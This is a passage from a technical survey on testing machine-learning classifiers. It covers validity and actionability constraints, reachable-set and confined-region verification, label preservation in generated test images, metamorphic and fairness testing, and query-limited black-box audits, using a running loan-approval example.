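A tester can check a validity constraint, such as R = D/I, by looking at the changed input x′ alone, because the constraint holds for every real input. An actionability constraint describes what a given person can do, so the tester has to compare x′ with the original input x. For example, changing an applicant's age from 30 to 24 violates an actionability constraint, even though an applicant can be 24.

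Limits on an attacker also compare x′ with x, but an attacker can change the record without changing the facts. Suppose the lender takes income from payslips, lets applicants state their own debt payments, and computes R itself. Our applicant can't alter I, but she can enter D as 0.8 while still paying 1.2. R is then 0.20, and the lender approves her. Her record satisfies the validity constraint even though her finances haven't changed.

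*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) uses a different distinction, between global and local feasibility. A counterfactual is globally feasible if it obeys the rules that apply to everyone, and locally feasible if it also suits one user, who may be unable to move city for family reasons. An age of 300 and a fall in age from 30 to 27 both break the global rules. Excluding both makes sense for advice, since neither change would help anyone. For testing, the two cases differ, because no applicant is 300 years old but many are 27.

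Some research on attacks separates the rules more usefully. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks for tabular data, enforces consistency rules on each record and separately minimises the attacker's effort.

### Writing the rules down

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) represents a change as a list of numbers a, one for each feature, so that x′ = x + a. Most rules can then be written as short formulas. The table adapts the paper's examples and adds the lender's equation.

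| Form of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The number of dependants stays the same | a = 0 |
| One-way change | A first-time applicant can become a repeat applicant, but not the reverse | a ≥ 0 |
| Causal effect | Each extra year of account history adds at least a year of age | a(history) ≤ a(age) |
| Whole number | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts | x′ ∈ {0, 1, …, 10} |
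| Category | A person is either married or single | x′(married) + x′(single) = 1 |
| Implication | People without a job work no hours | x′(hours) ≤ 168 · x′(employed) |
| Equation | The ratio follows from debts and income | x′(R) = x′(D) / x′(I) |

The first three rules in the table restrict the change a, so they describe what somebody can do. The last four restrict only x′, so they are validity constraints. A standard integer-programming solver can handle every rule except the ratio, which becomes linear once income is fixed.

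According to Kothari and colleagues, practitioners can take rules that apply to everyone from a data dictionary, which defines each column, but they have to ask individuals about personal limits. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) takes general rules from domain experts and personal ones from end-users. Participants in its user studies ranked counterfactuals higher when the search followed both kinds. When a rule is hard to write as a formula, Mahajan and colleagues let people accept or reject generated examples and retrain the generator on their answers.

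*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, sorts rules into those about which features can change, those about feature types and ranges, and those linking several features. It found 28 studies that enforced links between features, fewer than enforced either of the other two kinds of rule, and 13 that enforced all three. In 14 studies, the researchers wrote the rules by hand from domain knowledge.

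### Listing every input a person can reach

Once the rules exist, a tester can check whether a person has any way to change a decision. Kothari and colleagues do this with a reachable set, which is the set A(x) from the recourse problem written out in full, including the person's current input. A solver builds this list without using the classifier. It finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting input to the list, forbids that change and repeats until no permitted change remains. The tester then runs the classifier on every input in the list. If the classifier approves any of them, the person has a way to be approved. If it refuses them all and the list is complete, the tester has proved that the person's prediction is fixed. If it refuses them all but the solver ran out of time before completing the list, the method abstains because an unlisted input might still be approved.

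Suppose our applicant's income is fixed at 4 and she can reduce her debt payments in steps of 0.1, but not below 0.9. Her reachable set then has four inputs.

| D | R | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.300 | 1.00 | Refuse |
| 1.1 | 0.275 | 1.25 | Refuse |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 1.50 | Refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 1.75 | Refuse |

Approval needs a score of 2, so nothing the applicant can do will change the refusal. The tester can prove this without access to the scores, because four queries that all return "refused" are enough.

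A loan refusal that an applicant cannot change may be correct, since she may be unable to repay. It counts as a failure only if it breaks a stated requirement, for example that every applicant should have some way to earn approval. The operator of a filter for automated accounts has the opposite requirement and wants predictions that accounts cannot change, because a bot that can change its prediction can evade the filter.

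The list grows quickly as more features can change. If the application also recorded whether she had a guarantor and a savings account, and she could obtain both, the list would have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 inputs. Kothari and colleagues build the list faster by splitting the features into groups, with no rule linking features in different groups. D and R have to stay together, but the guarantor can form a separate group. This reduces solver time but not the number of queries, because a tester with black-box access still has to try every combination. The same list can be used to test any number of classifiers.

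Sometimes the queries are unnecessary. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and 30 of them are in an applicant's reachable set. A classifier that wrongly refuses fewer than 30 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 30, so the applicant has a way to be approved. This only helps when the data are dense enough for reachable sets to contain other people's records.

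Kothari and colleagues tested three types of classifier on three consumer credit datasets. Depending on the classifier and dataset, between 0.2 and 31.3 per cent of the people refused could not have reversed the decision through any allowed change to their features. On home-equity credit data, the figure was 31.3 per cent for a random forest and 22.3 per cent for boosted trees. The two ranked applicants by risk almost equally well, so an ordinary accuracy figure would not show this difference.

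They also checked DiCE, a widely used counterfactual search, against the complete lists. For the boosted trees on the same data, DiCE proposed a change that broke the rules for 42.1 per cent of refused applicants. For another 21.1 per cent, it found nothing even though a permitted change existed. A tester therefore can't treat an empty result from such a search as evidence that no permitted change would reverse the decision.

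### Sampling when the list is too long

A continuous feature has too many values to list. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the complete list with a random sample of reachable inputs, which also allows for effects that depend on chance. They define responsiveness as the probability that a randomly chosen permitted change produces the desired output. If that probability is at least τ, then n random inputs all miss with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. Keeping this below a chosen error rate α requires

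n > log α / log(1 − τ).

With α = 0.05, a tester needs at least 29 samples for τ = 0.1 and 299 for τ = 0.01. On a German credit dataset small enough to check exhaustively, a test with 30 samples detected 88 per cent of the unresponsive predictions and raised false alarms in 0.1 per cent of cases.

The guarantee is weaker than the one a complete list gives. Suppose our applicant could choose any level of debt payments between 0.799 and 1.2. She would be approved only at 0.8 or below, which is about 0.25 per cent of the range. A uniform sample of 299 inputs would miss that part 47 per cent of the time, and the test would then report her prediction as unresponsive. The report would be correct in the sense that under 1 per cent of her options lead to approval, but she could still get approved if she learned where the threshold is and chose a level of payments that met it.

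Cheon and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that used the records of 29,400 defendants in New York State to predict whether each would be rearrested within three years of release. Their rules let the number of prior arrests fall to zero, along with matching reductions in other counts of past offences, and let participation in programmes rise. Demographic and sentence features stayed fixed. Of the defendants who the classifier predicted would be rearrested, 17.3 per cent kept that prediction even with a cleared criminal history.

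### Regions where nobody can change the outcome

Testing people one at a time can miss those who are not in the data. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng et al., 2025) cites a British model for allocating donor livers that excluded all young patients, however ill they were. The paper calls a region confined if everyone who could be in it has a fixed prediction, and responsive if they can all change theirs. Many regions are neither. The paper's algorithm, ReVer, looks for confined regions that are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, because people can read a box as a simple rule.

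The lender example shows how it proves that a box is confined. Consider applicants aged 25 or over with an income of 4, and suppose that each can reduce her debt payments by some amount c of up to 0.3. The classifier approves such an applicant if her payments after the reduction are at most 0.8. Take a box in which D is at least 1.2. An approval would have to satisfy three inequalities:

D − c ≤ 0.8, c ≤ 0.3 and −D ≤ −1.2.

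Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false, so nobody in the box can be approved. The same argument works for any lower limit above 1.1. Applicants under 25 lose half a point, so their payments must fall to 0.6, and their confined region begins above 0.9. Applicants with payments above 0.9 but no higher than 1.1 are stuck only if they are under 25.

A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. ReVer chooses the limits of the box and the weights together, and makes the box as large as it can. It then excludes that box and searches for the next. Whole-number features complicate the proof, because a set of inequalities can have fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Lawless and colleagues prove that this makes no difference for several common types of rule. For other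 rules, they fix a few features and solve each case separately.

ReVer needs no data about people, but it needs a linear classifier and its weights. A tester with black-box access could use it only after recovering the weights. If the classifier returns its score and the tester knows that the score is linear in d features, d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover them. For other classifiers, the tester would have to sample inputs from the region, which can provide evidence that the region is confined but can't prove it.

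Lawless and colleagues compared ReVer with point-by-point checks on 890 regions from two credit datasets and one dataset of Twitter accounts. Each region was defined by a combination of values for features that nobody can change, such as age and gender. On the home-equity data, checking the training examples in each region suggested that 91.6 per cent of the regions were responsive, but only 54.2 per cent were. Checking 100 random inputs per region was more accurate but still wrongly suggested that 12.3 per cent of the regions were responsive. ReVer took less than five seconds per region on average.

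Most of the missed cases affected nobody in the test data. The check on training examples wrongly cleared 37.4 per cent of the home-equity regions, but only 1.9 per cent were regions where somebody in the test data had a fixed prediction. The others could contain such people, but none appeared in the test data. A larger population might include some of them, but a region defined by rules alone does not show how many people fall inside it.

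The clearest result comes from Pennsylvania, where a published scoring system uses 37 features to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Offenders with fewer than five points count as low-risk. ReVer found two confined regions based on age and gender. According to Cheon and colleagues, the system predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, regardless of his criminal history. Experts had scrutinised the system and third parties had periodically audited it, but none had noticed this.

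### What actionability constraints hide

No defendant could have made the changes that the rules in these two audits allowed. Nobody can erase a prior arrest, and the Pennsylvania rules also allowed the current conviction to change. The researchers wanted to know whether any criminal record would give a person of that age and gender a better prediction. Realistic actionability constraints would have prevented this test, because they would have held the criminal record fixed along with age and gender.

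An actionability constraint generally removes comparisons between people. For example, Mahajan and colleagues reject a counterfactual that raises a person's education to a master's degree without raising their age, because earning a degree takes time. But other people of the same age may well have a master's degree already, and a tester needs to know how the classifier treats them when they apply for loans.

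Actionability constraints can hide the lender's age fault, because a test for discrimination has to change the feature they protect. If a search starts from the refused 24-year-old and holds her age fixed, it will find that the lender would approve her with debt payments of 0.6 instead of 0.8. This is sound advice, but it doesn't reveal the fault. To expose it, the tester has to change her age to 25. A rule that age can only increase would permit that change, but it would block the same comparison starting from a 30-year-old.

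Validity constraints still apply to such a test. If the form recorded years in employment, changing only the age of a 30-year-old with 12 years of work to 20 would create an impossible applicant, and any change in the decision would be hard to interpret.

Testing with every constraint in place can show that a prediction is fixed, but not why. To find the reason, Cheon and colleagues relax one rule at a time and measure how much more often the prediction changes. Among 5,084 people with fixed predictions, the largest increases came from letting the age at release and the record of drug abuse vary. This showed that the classifier relied on those features more than on criminal history.

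Actionability constraints are still useful for testing requirements about actions, such as that applicants can earn approval or that bots cannot evade a filter, because these tests have to model what people or bots can do. Causal rules also keep related features consistent when one of them changes. The constraints do not remove any recorded person from the test, because every reachable set includes its starting point.

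A smaller search space can also reduce the number of queries, as Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) found in *PACE*. Their search tries every change permitted by a set of hand-written logic rules, starting with changes to a single feature. They tested it on a classifier that predicts from five features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rules fixed age and sex, allowed education to move one level at a time, limited changes of occupation to listed pairs, and let weekly hours move by up to ten. When PACE changed the prediction, it had tried about 5 candidates on average, compared with 31 for an unconstrained random search.

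But PACE succeeded for only 24 per cent of people, against 78 per cent for the random search. The rules caused most of this gap. When Iakovets and colleagues loosened them, raising the average number of permitted inputs from 57 to 925, an exhaustive search changed the prediction for 83 per cent. A tester using the strict rules might have wrongly concluded that the classifier's decisions were stable, because the rules kept the search from reaching inputs that would change them.

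A tester searching for failures should therefore always enforce validity constraints, but should enforce actionability constraints only when the requirement being tested concerns what somebody can do. A test of whether people can deceive the classifier should use limits on what an attacker can change, and these may allow changes that no honest applicant could make.

### Learned, missing and wrong rules

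Writing rules by hand is slow, so some methods learn them. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and causal constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2025) presents DANCE, which builds a graph of how features depend on each other, either from data or with an expert's help. In the linear version, the graph predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the features that influence it. The search then applies a penalty equal to the average squared gap between the actual and predicted values. In a dataset of wines, for example, the learned graph links more residual sugar with less alcohol.

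A learned relation like this describes typical inputs, and a real input can depart from it. Suppose the method learned the lender's ratio from applicants with incomes near $4,000 and arrived at R ≈ 0.30 + 0.25D − 0.075I. For the impossible applicant with an income of 4, debt payments of 1.2 and a ratio of 0.20, the gap is 0.10. For a real applicant with the same debt payments and an income of 10, the true ratio is 0.12, the formula gives −0.15, and the gap is 0.27. The squared penalty is about seven times as large for the real applicant. DANCE can also learn tables of probabilities, which capture curved relations, but it must first group continuous values into bins, so it can only approximate an exact equation. Mahajan and colleagues add that data alone cannot reveal causal rules, such as the rule that age never falls.

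The penalty is also only one term in a weighted sum, so the search can accept a violation if the other terms improve enough. Bobek and colleagues ran DANCE on 140 datasets with and without the penalty. The penalty raised plausibility by about 20 per cent, but the counterfactuals were less diverse and changed more features. Less diversity is a drawback for a tester, who wants to find unrelated faults.

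The rules experts write depend on their purpose. In a case study with an email marketing company, DANCE suggested improvements to campaigns that a classifier had rated as poor. The researchers barred changes to a campaign's topic and message composition because they wanted small changes to what recipients see before opening an email. The classifier was right about 67 per cent of the time. A tester who wanted to find where it goes wrong would have to lift that ban, since some of the errors may depend on the topic.

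A missing rule makes decisions look easier to change than they are. In the lender example, a tester who leaves out R = D/I can lower R alone to 0.20, so the refusal that four queries proved to be fixed appears reversible. Kothari and colleagues measured this effect on the home-equity data with a logistic regression classifier. Under the full rules, 22.2 per cent of refusals were fixed. When they gave an earlier method for linear classifiers only the simplest rules, about features that cannot change, whole numbers and ranges, it proposed a change for 99.9 per cent of people, and for 95.5 per cent that change broke the full rules.

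Approximate rules can mislead in the other direction. Cheon and colleagues trained classifiers to detect Twitter bots and looked for one that bots could not evade. Under a simplified, convex version of the rules, bots appeared unable to change any of the chosen classifier's predictions. Under the exact rules, they could change 57.1 per cent of them. Selecting a classifier with the exact rules reduced this to 9.9 per cent and lowered accuracy slightly.

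Some published rules contain mistakes. For one credit dataset, Kothari and colleagues let the features for real-estate loans only increase, then add a joint rule under which they can only decrease, so the two rules together would freeze those features. The same list lets the indicator for a debt ratio of at least 1 switch on but never off, so a borrower whose debt payments exceed her income could never bring them back below it. A rule that is too strict shrinks the reachable set, which can only increase the number of fixed predictions. The printed formula for employment, which Lawless and colleagues reprint unchanged, swaps its two features and would let a person without a job work 40 hours a week.

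A method's own score cannot reveal such mistakes. PACE has a perfect plausibility score because Iakovets and colleagues define plausibility as obeying the rules. Yet the rules let a person with a bachelor's degree go back to a lower qualification, and let education rise while age stays fixed, a change that Mahajan and colleagues reject. Distance to the training data is more informative because it doesn't depend on the rules. On average, PACE's results were 0.35 from their five nearest training examples, compared with 0.94 for the unconstrained search, so the rules did keep the search closer to real data.

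Validity constraints are easier to check than actionability constraints. If a genuine record breaks a validity constraint, the constraint is wrong, so a tester can check these constraints against all the available data without querying the classifier. Actionability constraints concern changes over time, so checking them requires records that follow the same people. Without such records, Kothari and colleagues suggest keeping only the constraints that everyone involved accepts. A refusal that is fixed under those constraints will stay fixed under any stricter set. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under several plausible versions of the rules. One more step would change our applicant's result. If she can reduce her debt payments to 0.8 instead of 0.9, the fifth input scores exactly 2 and the lender approves her.

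## Deciding whether a changed decision is an error

A search can satisfy every validity constraint and still return only correct decisions. If our 30-year-old applicant cuts her debt payments from $1,200 to $800 a month, the lender may be right to approve her. In that case, the search has found a counterfactual but no failure. To recognise failures, a tester also needs an error test, a way to decide whether an output is wrong.

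### Real changes and changes on paper

Whether the approval is right depends on how the payments on her record fell. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, where the classifier's decision changes, from improvement, where the real outcome changes too. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid with a classifier that relies partly on symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is just as likely to have the virus.

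Suppose that 75 per cent of applicants with our applicant's original finances would repay a loan, as would 85 per cent of those who really pay $800 a month on their debts. Her chance of repaying rises to about 85 per cent if she pays down her debts, but stays at 75 per cent if she only enters 0.8 on the form. The classifier receives the same input and approves her in both cases, so a tester who sees only the input and output cannot tell them apart. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, 2026) gives another lending example, in which people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores without becoming more able to repay.

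Removing features that people can manipulate is not always a good remedy. König and colleagues point out that such features, like the symptoms in their example, can predict the outcome very well, so a classifier that relied on them less might be less accurate. If the lender requires the classifier to resist false entries, a tester should count approvals based on them as failures.

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by closeness as well as misclassification. A counterfactual is the input nearest to x that the classifier labels differently, while an adversarial example can be any misclassified input within a chosen distance of x.

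A search for errors therefore doesn't need to find the nearest input that changes the decision. If it stops there, the new decision may be correct, and the search may miss an error slightly further away. But a more distant input may also differ in a feature that had no effect, such as gender, and that feature would look like a cause of the change.

### The label-preservation condition

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a formal condition for errors on realistic inputs. Let y be the true class of the original input x, and let p be the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows. A changed input x′ that stays within this distribution is an adversarial example if

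f(x′) ≠ y and p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other class y′.

For a changed decision to be an error, the classifier must give x′ a label other than y, and y must still be the most probable class for x′. The second requirement is called label preservation. If a search alters a handwritten 5 and the classifier labels the result a 6, the classifier is wrong only if the image is still more likely to be a 5 than a 6. A plausibility constraint doesn't ensure label preservation, since a clear 6 is also a plausible image.

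The condition needs adjusting when some errors cost more than others. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one she doesn't. It should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent. Our applicant's chance is 75 per cent with her original finances and 85 per cent after she pays down her debts. She is more likely than not to repay in both cases, so by the formal condition her true class never changed and the original refusal was an error. But given the lender's costs, it was right to refuse her at first and approve her later. A tester should judge each decision against the best one given these costs, rather than against the most probable outcome. The probabilities are also hard to estimate for people like her, because a lender only finds out whether applicants repay if it approves them.

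Stutz and colleagues preserve labels by training a separate encoder and generator for each class. A search that starts from an image of a 5 can then produce only what its generator has learned from 5s. How well this preserves labels depends on the quality of the generator, and their learned generators sometimes produced letters that did not quite belong to the class.

### What people saw in generated images

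Many testing tools rely on the assumption that small changes preserve the label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked this assumption for five tools that generate test images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels directly, DeepXplore by changing the brightness or covering patches of the image and DLFuzz by adding faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model. Sinvad changes the model's latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of its early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit.

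The three tasks were classifying handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and general photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Each tool produced 100 images for each digit task. Every tool except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to represent general photographs, also produced 20 images for the ImageNet task. The starting images all showed a 5 in the digit tasks and a pizza in the ImageNet task. The classifier gave every generated image a different label than the starting image, so each tool would have counted all its images as errors.

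In the study, 220 people on a crowdsourcing platform then said what the images showed. Two people assessed each image, which counted as valid if both assigned it a class from the task and invalid if both said it belonged to none. The percentages leave out images on which the two disagreed. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, because people can recognise a dog in an obviously altered photograph.

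The table shows the results for house numbers. SelfOracle is one of two automated validators in the study. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the number of images that both people recognised and that still showed a 5.

| Tool | What it changes | Valid according to SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label | Confirmed errors per 100 images |
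|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 99% | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | Generator's early layers | 100% | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 1% | 61% | 9% | 4 |

Sinvad's results count against using plausibility as the only constraint. People judged 90 per cent of its house-number images valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed a 5. One had become a clear 1, so the classifier would be right to label it as a 1. Labelling it as a 7 would be an error, but the study did not count such errors.

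Overall, DLFuzz produced the most images that people recognised, with at least 96 per cent valid on every task, although it has no model of what images look like. On handwritten digits it produced 98 confirmed errors per 100 images, against 56 for Sinvad and 50 for Feature Perturbations. On general photographs, however, all 20 images from Feature Perturbations were confirmed errors, against 19 from DLFuzz and 5 from Sinvad. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Feature Perturbations did better than Sinvad because it keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. A generator can therefore preserve labels if the search limits how far it changes those values.

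The comparison has limits. DeepXplore and DLFuzz do not work with black-box access, and Riccio and Tonella consider the pixel changes these tools make unlikely to occur in use unless a camera malfunctions. The results come from one starting class per task. The house-number images are small, blurry and hard to read in any case, and the two assessors disagreed on about a quarter to a third of them.

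### Where automated validators go wrong

Having people check every image is slow, so the study also tested whether software could do it. SelfOracle and the other validator, DAIV, both use an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and reject images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. On average, their verdicts matched people's on 78 per cent of images.

Most of this agreement came from images that everyone accepted. In the published counts, both assessors rejected 95 images across the three tasks. SelfOracle rejected 29 of these, all of them house numbers from DeepJanus. It accepted all 65 invalid images from the other tools and tasks, and DAIV accepted 55 of them. Some of DeepXplore's brightness changes turned digits almost completely white or black, and an autoencoder can probably rebuild a nearly blank image easily. On ImageNet, the validators accepted everything, including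 images that people saw as incoherent patches. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns enough low-level features to rebuild almost any image.

The validators also rejected images that people could read. DeepJanus draws house numbers in black and white, but the validators were trained on colour photographs. SelfOracle accepted 1 per cent of the drawings and DAIV none, whereas people accepted 61 per cent. Only four of those images were confirmed errors, so a tester who trusted the validators would have missed few errors. But DeepXplore's handwritten digits often had backgrounds that were not completely black, and SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 that people accepted. Filtering with it would have discarded at least 54 of the 69 confirmed errors. Whether those errors matter depends on whether the classifier will ever receive digits on such backgrounds.

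Later studies have continued to use human assessors. In *XMutant* (2025), assessors first had to recognise a digit, and the label counted as preserved only if that digit was the intended one. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) moved latent codes towards their average, which raised the share of handwritten digits that people judged valid from 44 to as much as 80 per cent.

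### Pairs that differ only in a protected feature

Nobody can tell whether an applicant will repay a loan just by reading the application, as they could identify a digit by looking at an image. Some error tests avoid this problem by comparing outputs instead of checking each one on its own. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general method, metamorphic testing, for cases where the right output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the original and new outputs are related as they should be.

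Tests for discrimination are a common example. *Fairness Testing* (2017) gave an early formal definition of such testing for software and used a causal measure of discrimination. *Latent Imitator* (2023) looks for pairs of inputs that differ only in protected features, such as gender, race or age, and receive different decisions.

In the lender example, an applicant aged 30 with an income (I) of 4 and debt payments (D) of 0.8 scores 2 and gets the loan, while one aged 24 with the same finances scores 1.5 and does not. Under the lender's policy on age, this difference in decisions is an error whether or not either applicant would repay, but the test doesn't show which decision is wrong.

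The same fault can go undetected for other inputs if the classifier returns only labels. With debt payments of 1.2, the two applicants score 1 and 0.5, and the lender refuses both. With payments of 0.4, they score 3 and 2.5, and the lender approves both. A tester who can see the scores can detect the half-point penalty from any of these pairs, but one who sees only labels has to find a pair inside the failure region, where the older applicant scores at least 2 but less than 2.5.

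The test also depends on a requirement that the feature should not affect the decision. US law on age is less strict than our lender's policy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. A lender may also use a separate scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger. The age pair therefore shows a breach of the lender's policy but not necessarily of the law. The same rules generally forbid lenders to consider race or sex, so a pair that differed only in one of those would be much stronger evidence of a legal breach.

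It is harder to decide whether everything else should stay the same. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) describe a university that denies Clara tenure because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and is also denied tenure, so comparing her with him shows no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that motherhood reduces the number of papers women publish. If she would otherwise have published 18, the right comparison may be with Vincent, who has 18 papers and tenure.

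Álvarez and Ruggieri measured how much this choice matters using records of 21,790 law school applicants. Their decision rule admitted applicants on a weighted sum of grades and test scores. One method compared each non-white applicant with groups of similar applicants, using their actual grades and scores. The other first used a causal model to estimate the grades and scores the applicant would have had if they were white. With groups of 50, the first method flagged 61 possible cases of racial discrimination and the second flagged 337. For gender, the counts were much closer, at 229 and 253.

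The rule in this experiment did not use race, so a tester who changed only the race on an application would never see a different decision. Exact pairs can reveal that a classifier uses a protected feature directly, but not that it disadvantages a group through other features. Adjusted comparisons can reveal such a disadvantage, but they depend on a causal model that others may dispute, and they don't show whether the disadvantage is justified. *fAux* (2022), a fairness test that looks for features linked to protected ones, leaves that judgement to a person. It gives the example of working hours, which differ on average between women and men but are a fair basis for predicting income.

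### Changes with a known effect

The same approach works with any change whose effect the tester knows in advance. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules for text. Many require the output to stay the same, for example after a paraphrase, while others require it to change, as when the tester adds a negation. A search that looks only for changed decisions would miss violations of the second group, where the error is an unchanged decision.

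Cho and colleagues applied 36 of the rules to three language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed. In one, a paraphrase led GPT-4 to change its answer about whether one sentence followed from another. Its first answer was correct, but the test showed without a label that the two answers could not both be right.

However, many of the failures were false alarms. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and reported a "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%". This wording is contradictory, so the share of false alarms could be about 40 or about 60 per cent. The researchers attribute most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing on text. An automatic paraphrase, for instance, can change the meaning and therefore the right answer, which is the label-preservation problem again.

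For tabular data, the rule often specifies which way the output may move when a feature changes. For the lender, a higher income I with the same debts D should never lower the score. The score is I − 10D/I, which always rises with I, so the classifier passes this test for every applicant. The test misses the classifier's fault with age because a test of this kind finds only the faults that its rule covers.

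The rule can also be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) tested three classifiers that predict heart disease on 61 patients. One rule required the prediction to stay about the same when the patient's sex was swapped, and the classifiers broke it in 28 to 87 per cent of cases. But heart disease rates differ between men and women, so a classifier that uses sex may be right to do so. The rules had not yet been reviewed by clinicians or checked against patient data.

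Under another rule, a larger ST depression, a warning sign on a heart trace, should not lower the predicted risk. The classifiers broke this rule in at least 77 per cent of cases, possibly because of a fault in the data. The study reports disease in 54.5 per cent of the 303 patients in the full dataset, but the original records show it in 139 of them, or 46 per cent, which suggests that someone may have swapped the labels for sick and healthy. Ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal a swap that affected the training and test data alike.

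Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading and retraining the classifiers. The rate of violations on the blood pressure rule fell to zero, from between 31 and 67 per cent, but only because their plausibility filter rejected all 61 changed inputs as impossible, so no test ran. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting separately the tests that pass, the tests that it skips and the inputs to which the rule doesn't apply. It also screens each rule before using it.

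Freiesleben suggests a general way to choose such rules, based on knowing which features cause the real outcome. Changing only causally irrelevant features of a correctly classified input should not change the decision. A complete causal model is rarely available and may not make sense for pixels, but he argues that partial causal knowledge will often be enough to show that a changed decision is unjustified.

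### Disagreement between models

If two classifiers for the same task give different labels to an input that has one correct label, at least one is wrong. Riccio and Tonella note that DeepXplore originally looked for such disagreements between several networks, and that they modified it to test one at a time. The comparison needs no rule about features, but it does need a second classifier and a way to decide which one is wrong.

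Comparing two classifiers also misses any error that both make. Suppose two classifiers each give the wrong decision for 5 per cent of applicants. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 95 per cent of the applicants the first gets wrong. If they share four-fifths of their errors, they disagree on only 20 per cent. Classifiers that learned from the same records are likely to share many errors. A second lender that also took half a point from applicants under 25 would make the same decision as the first for all of them, so the comparison would not reveal the age fault.

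Disagreement between two classifiers is weak evidence of an error when the input has no correct label. For example, lowering an applicant's debt ratio without changing the amounts it is calculated from produces an applicant who could not exist. A classifier that calculates the ratio itself will disagree with one that takes it from the form, so this comparison needs validity constraints too.

### Simulators that fix the answer

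A simulator can supply the true label because the tester chooses it before generating the input. Stutz and colleagues built one that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifts, stretches and rotates them. A search can vary the font and position while keeping the letter fixed, so any prediction other than that letter is an error.

This works only if the finished image still shows the chosen letter. The simulator can rotate letters by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. The simulator would still record it as an H and count the answer "I" as an error. The images must also resemble those the classifier receives in use, or the errors may never occur in practice.

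Loans are harder to simulate than letters. A simulator of borrowers would need a rule for who repays, and that rule would be uncertain for applicants the lender has always refused. An apparent error found this way might therefore come from the simulator rather than the classifier.

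## Searching with queries alone

A tester who can recognise an error still has to find one, and each input tried uses part of the query budget. Testers cannot try every input, even with tabular data. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records, so 4,000 queries would cover less than 0.05 per cent of the possible records in the smallest dataset.

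### What an outside tester has

The owner of a deployed classifier may limit queries to protect the service from overload and make the model harder to copy, and some owners charge for each query (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models*). An outside tester usually also lacks training data.

Recent studies of outside audits show how much a limited budget can establish. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test whether a classifier's approval rates for two groups differ by more than a tolerance δ, which they set at 0.05. The auditor sends records in random order and after each answer computes

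Λ = log [ max L(p₁, p₂) over |p₁ − p₂| > δ ] − log [ max L(p₁, p₂) over |p₁ − p₂| ≤ δ ].

L is the probability of the answers so far if the two groups' true approval rates were p₁ and p₂. A high Λ means that a gap above the tolerance explains the answers better than a gap within it. The auditor reports a violation once Λ reaches 2.77, reports compliance once it falls to −1.56, and otherwise stops without a verdict after 4,000 queries.

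The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. On Californian census data, where the gap between men and women was about 0.09, the audit used about 2,400 labels on average and was inconclusive in 25 to 30 per cent of runs. With logits, the raw values from which a network computes its probabilities, it needed about 700 queries. On an older census dataset, where the gap was 0.17, about 200 labels were enough. However, the tests that use scores or logits measure a slightly different gap, because they compare the groups' average outputs instead of the classifier's decisions.

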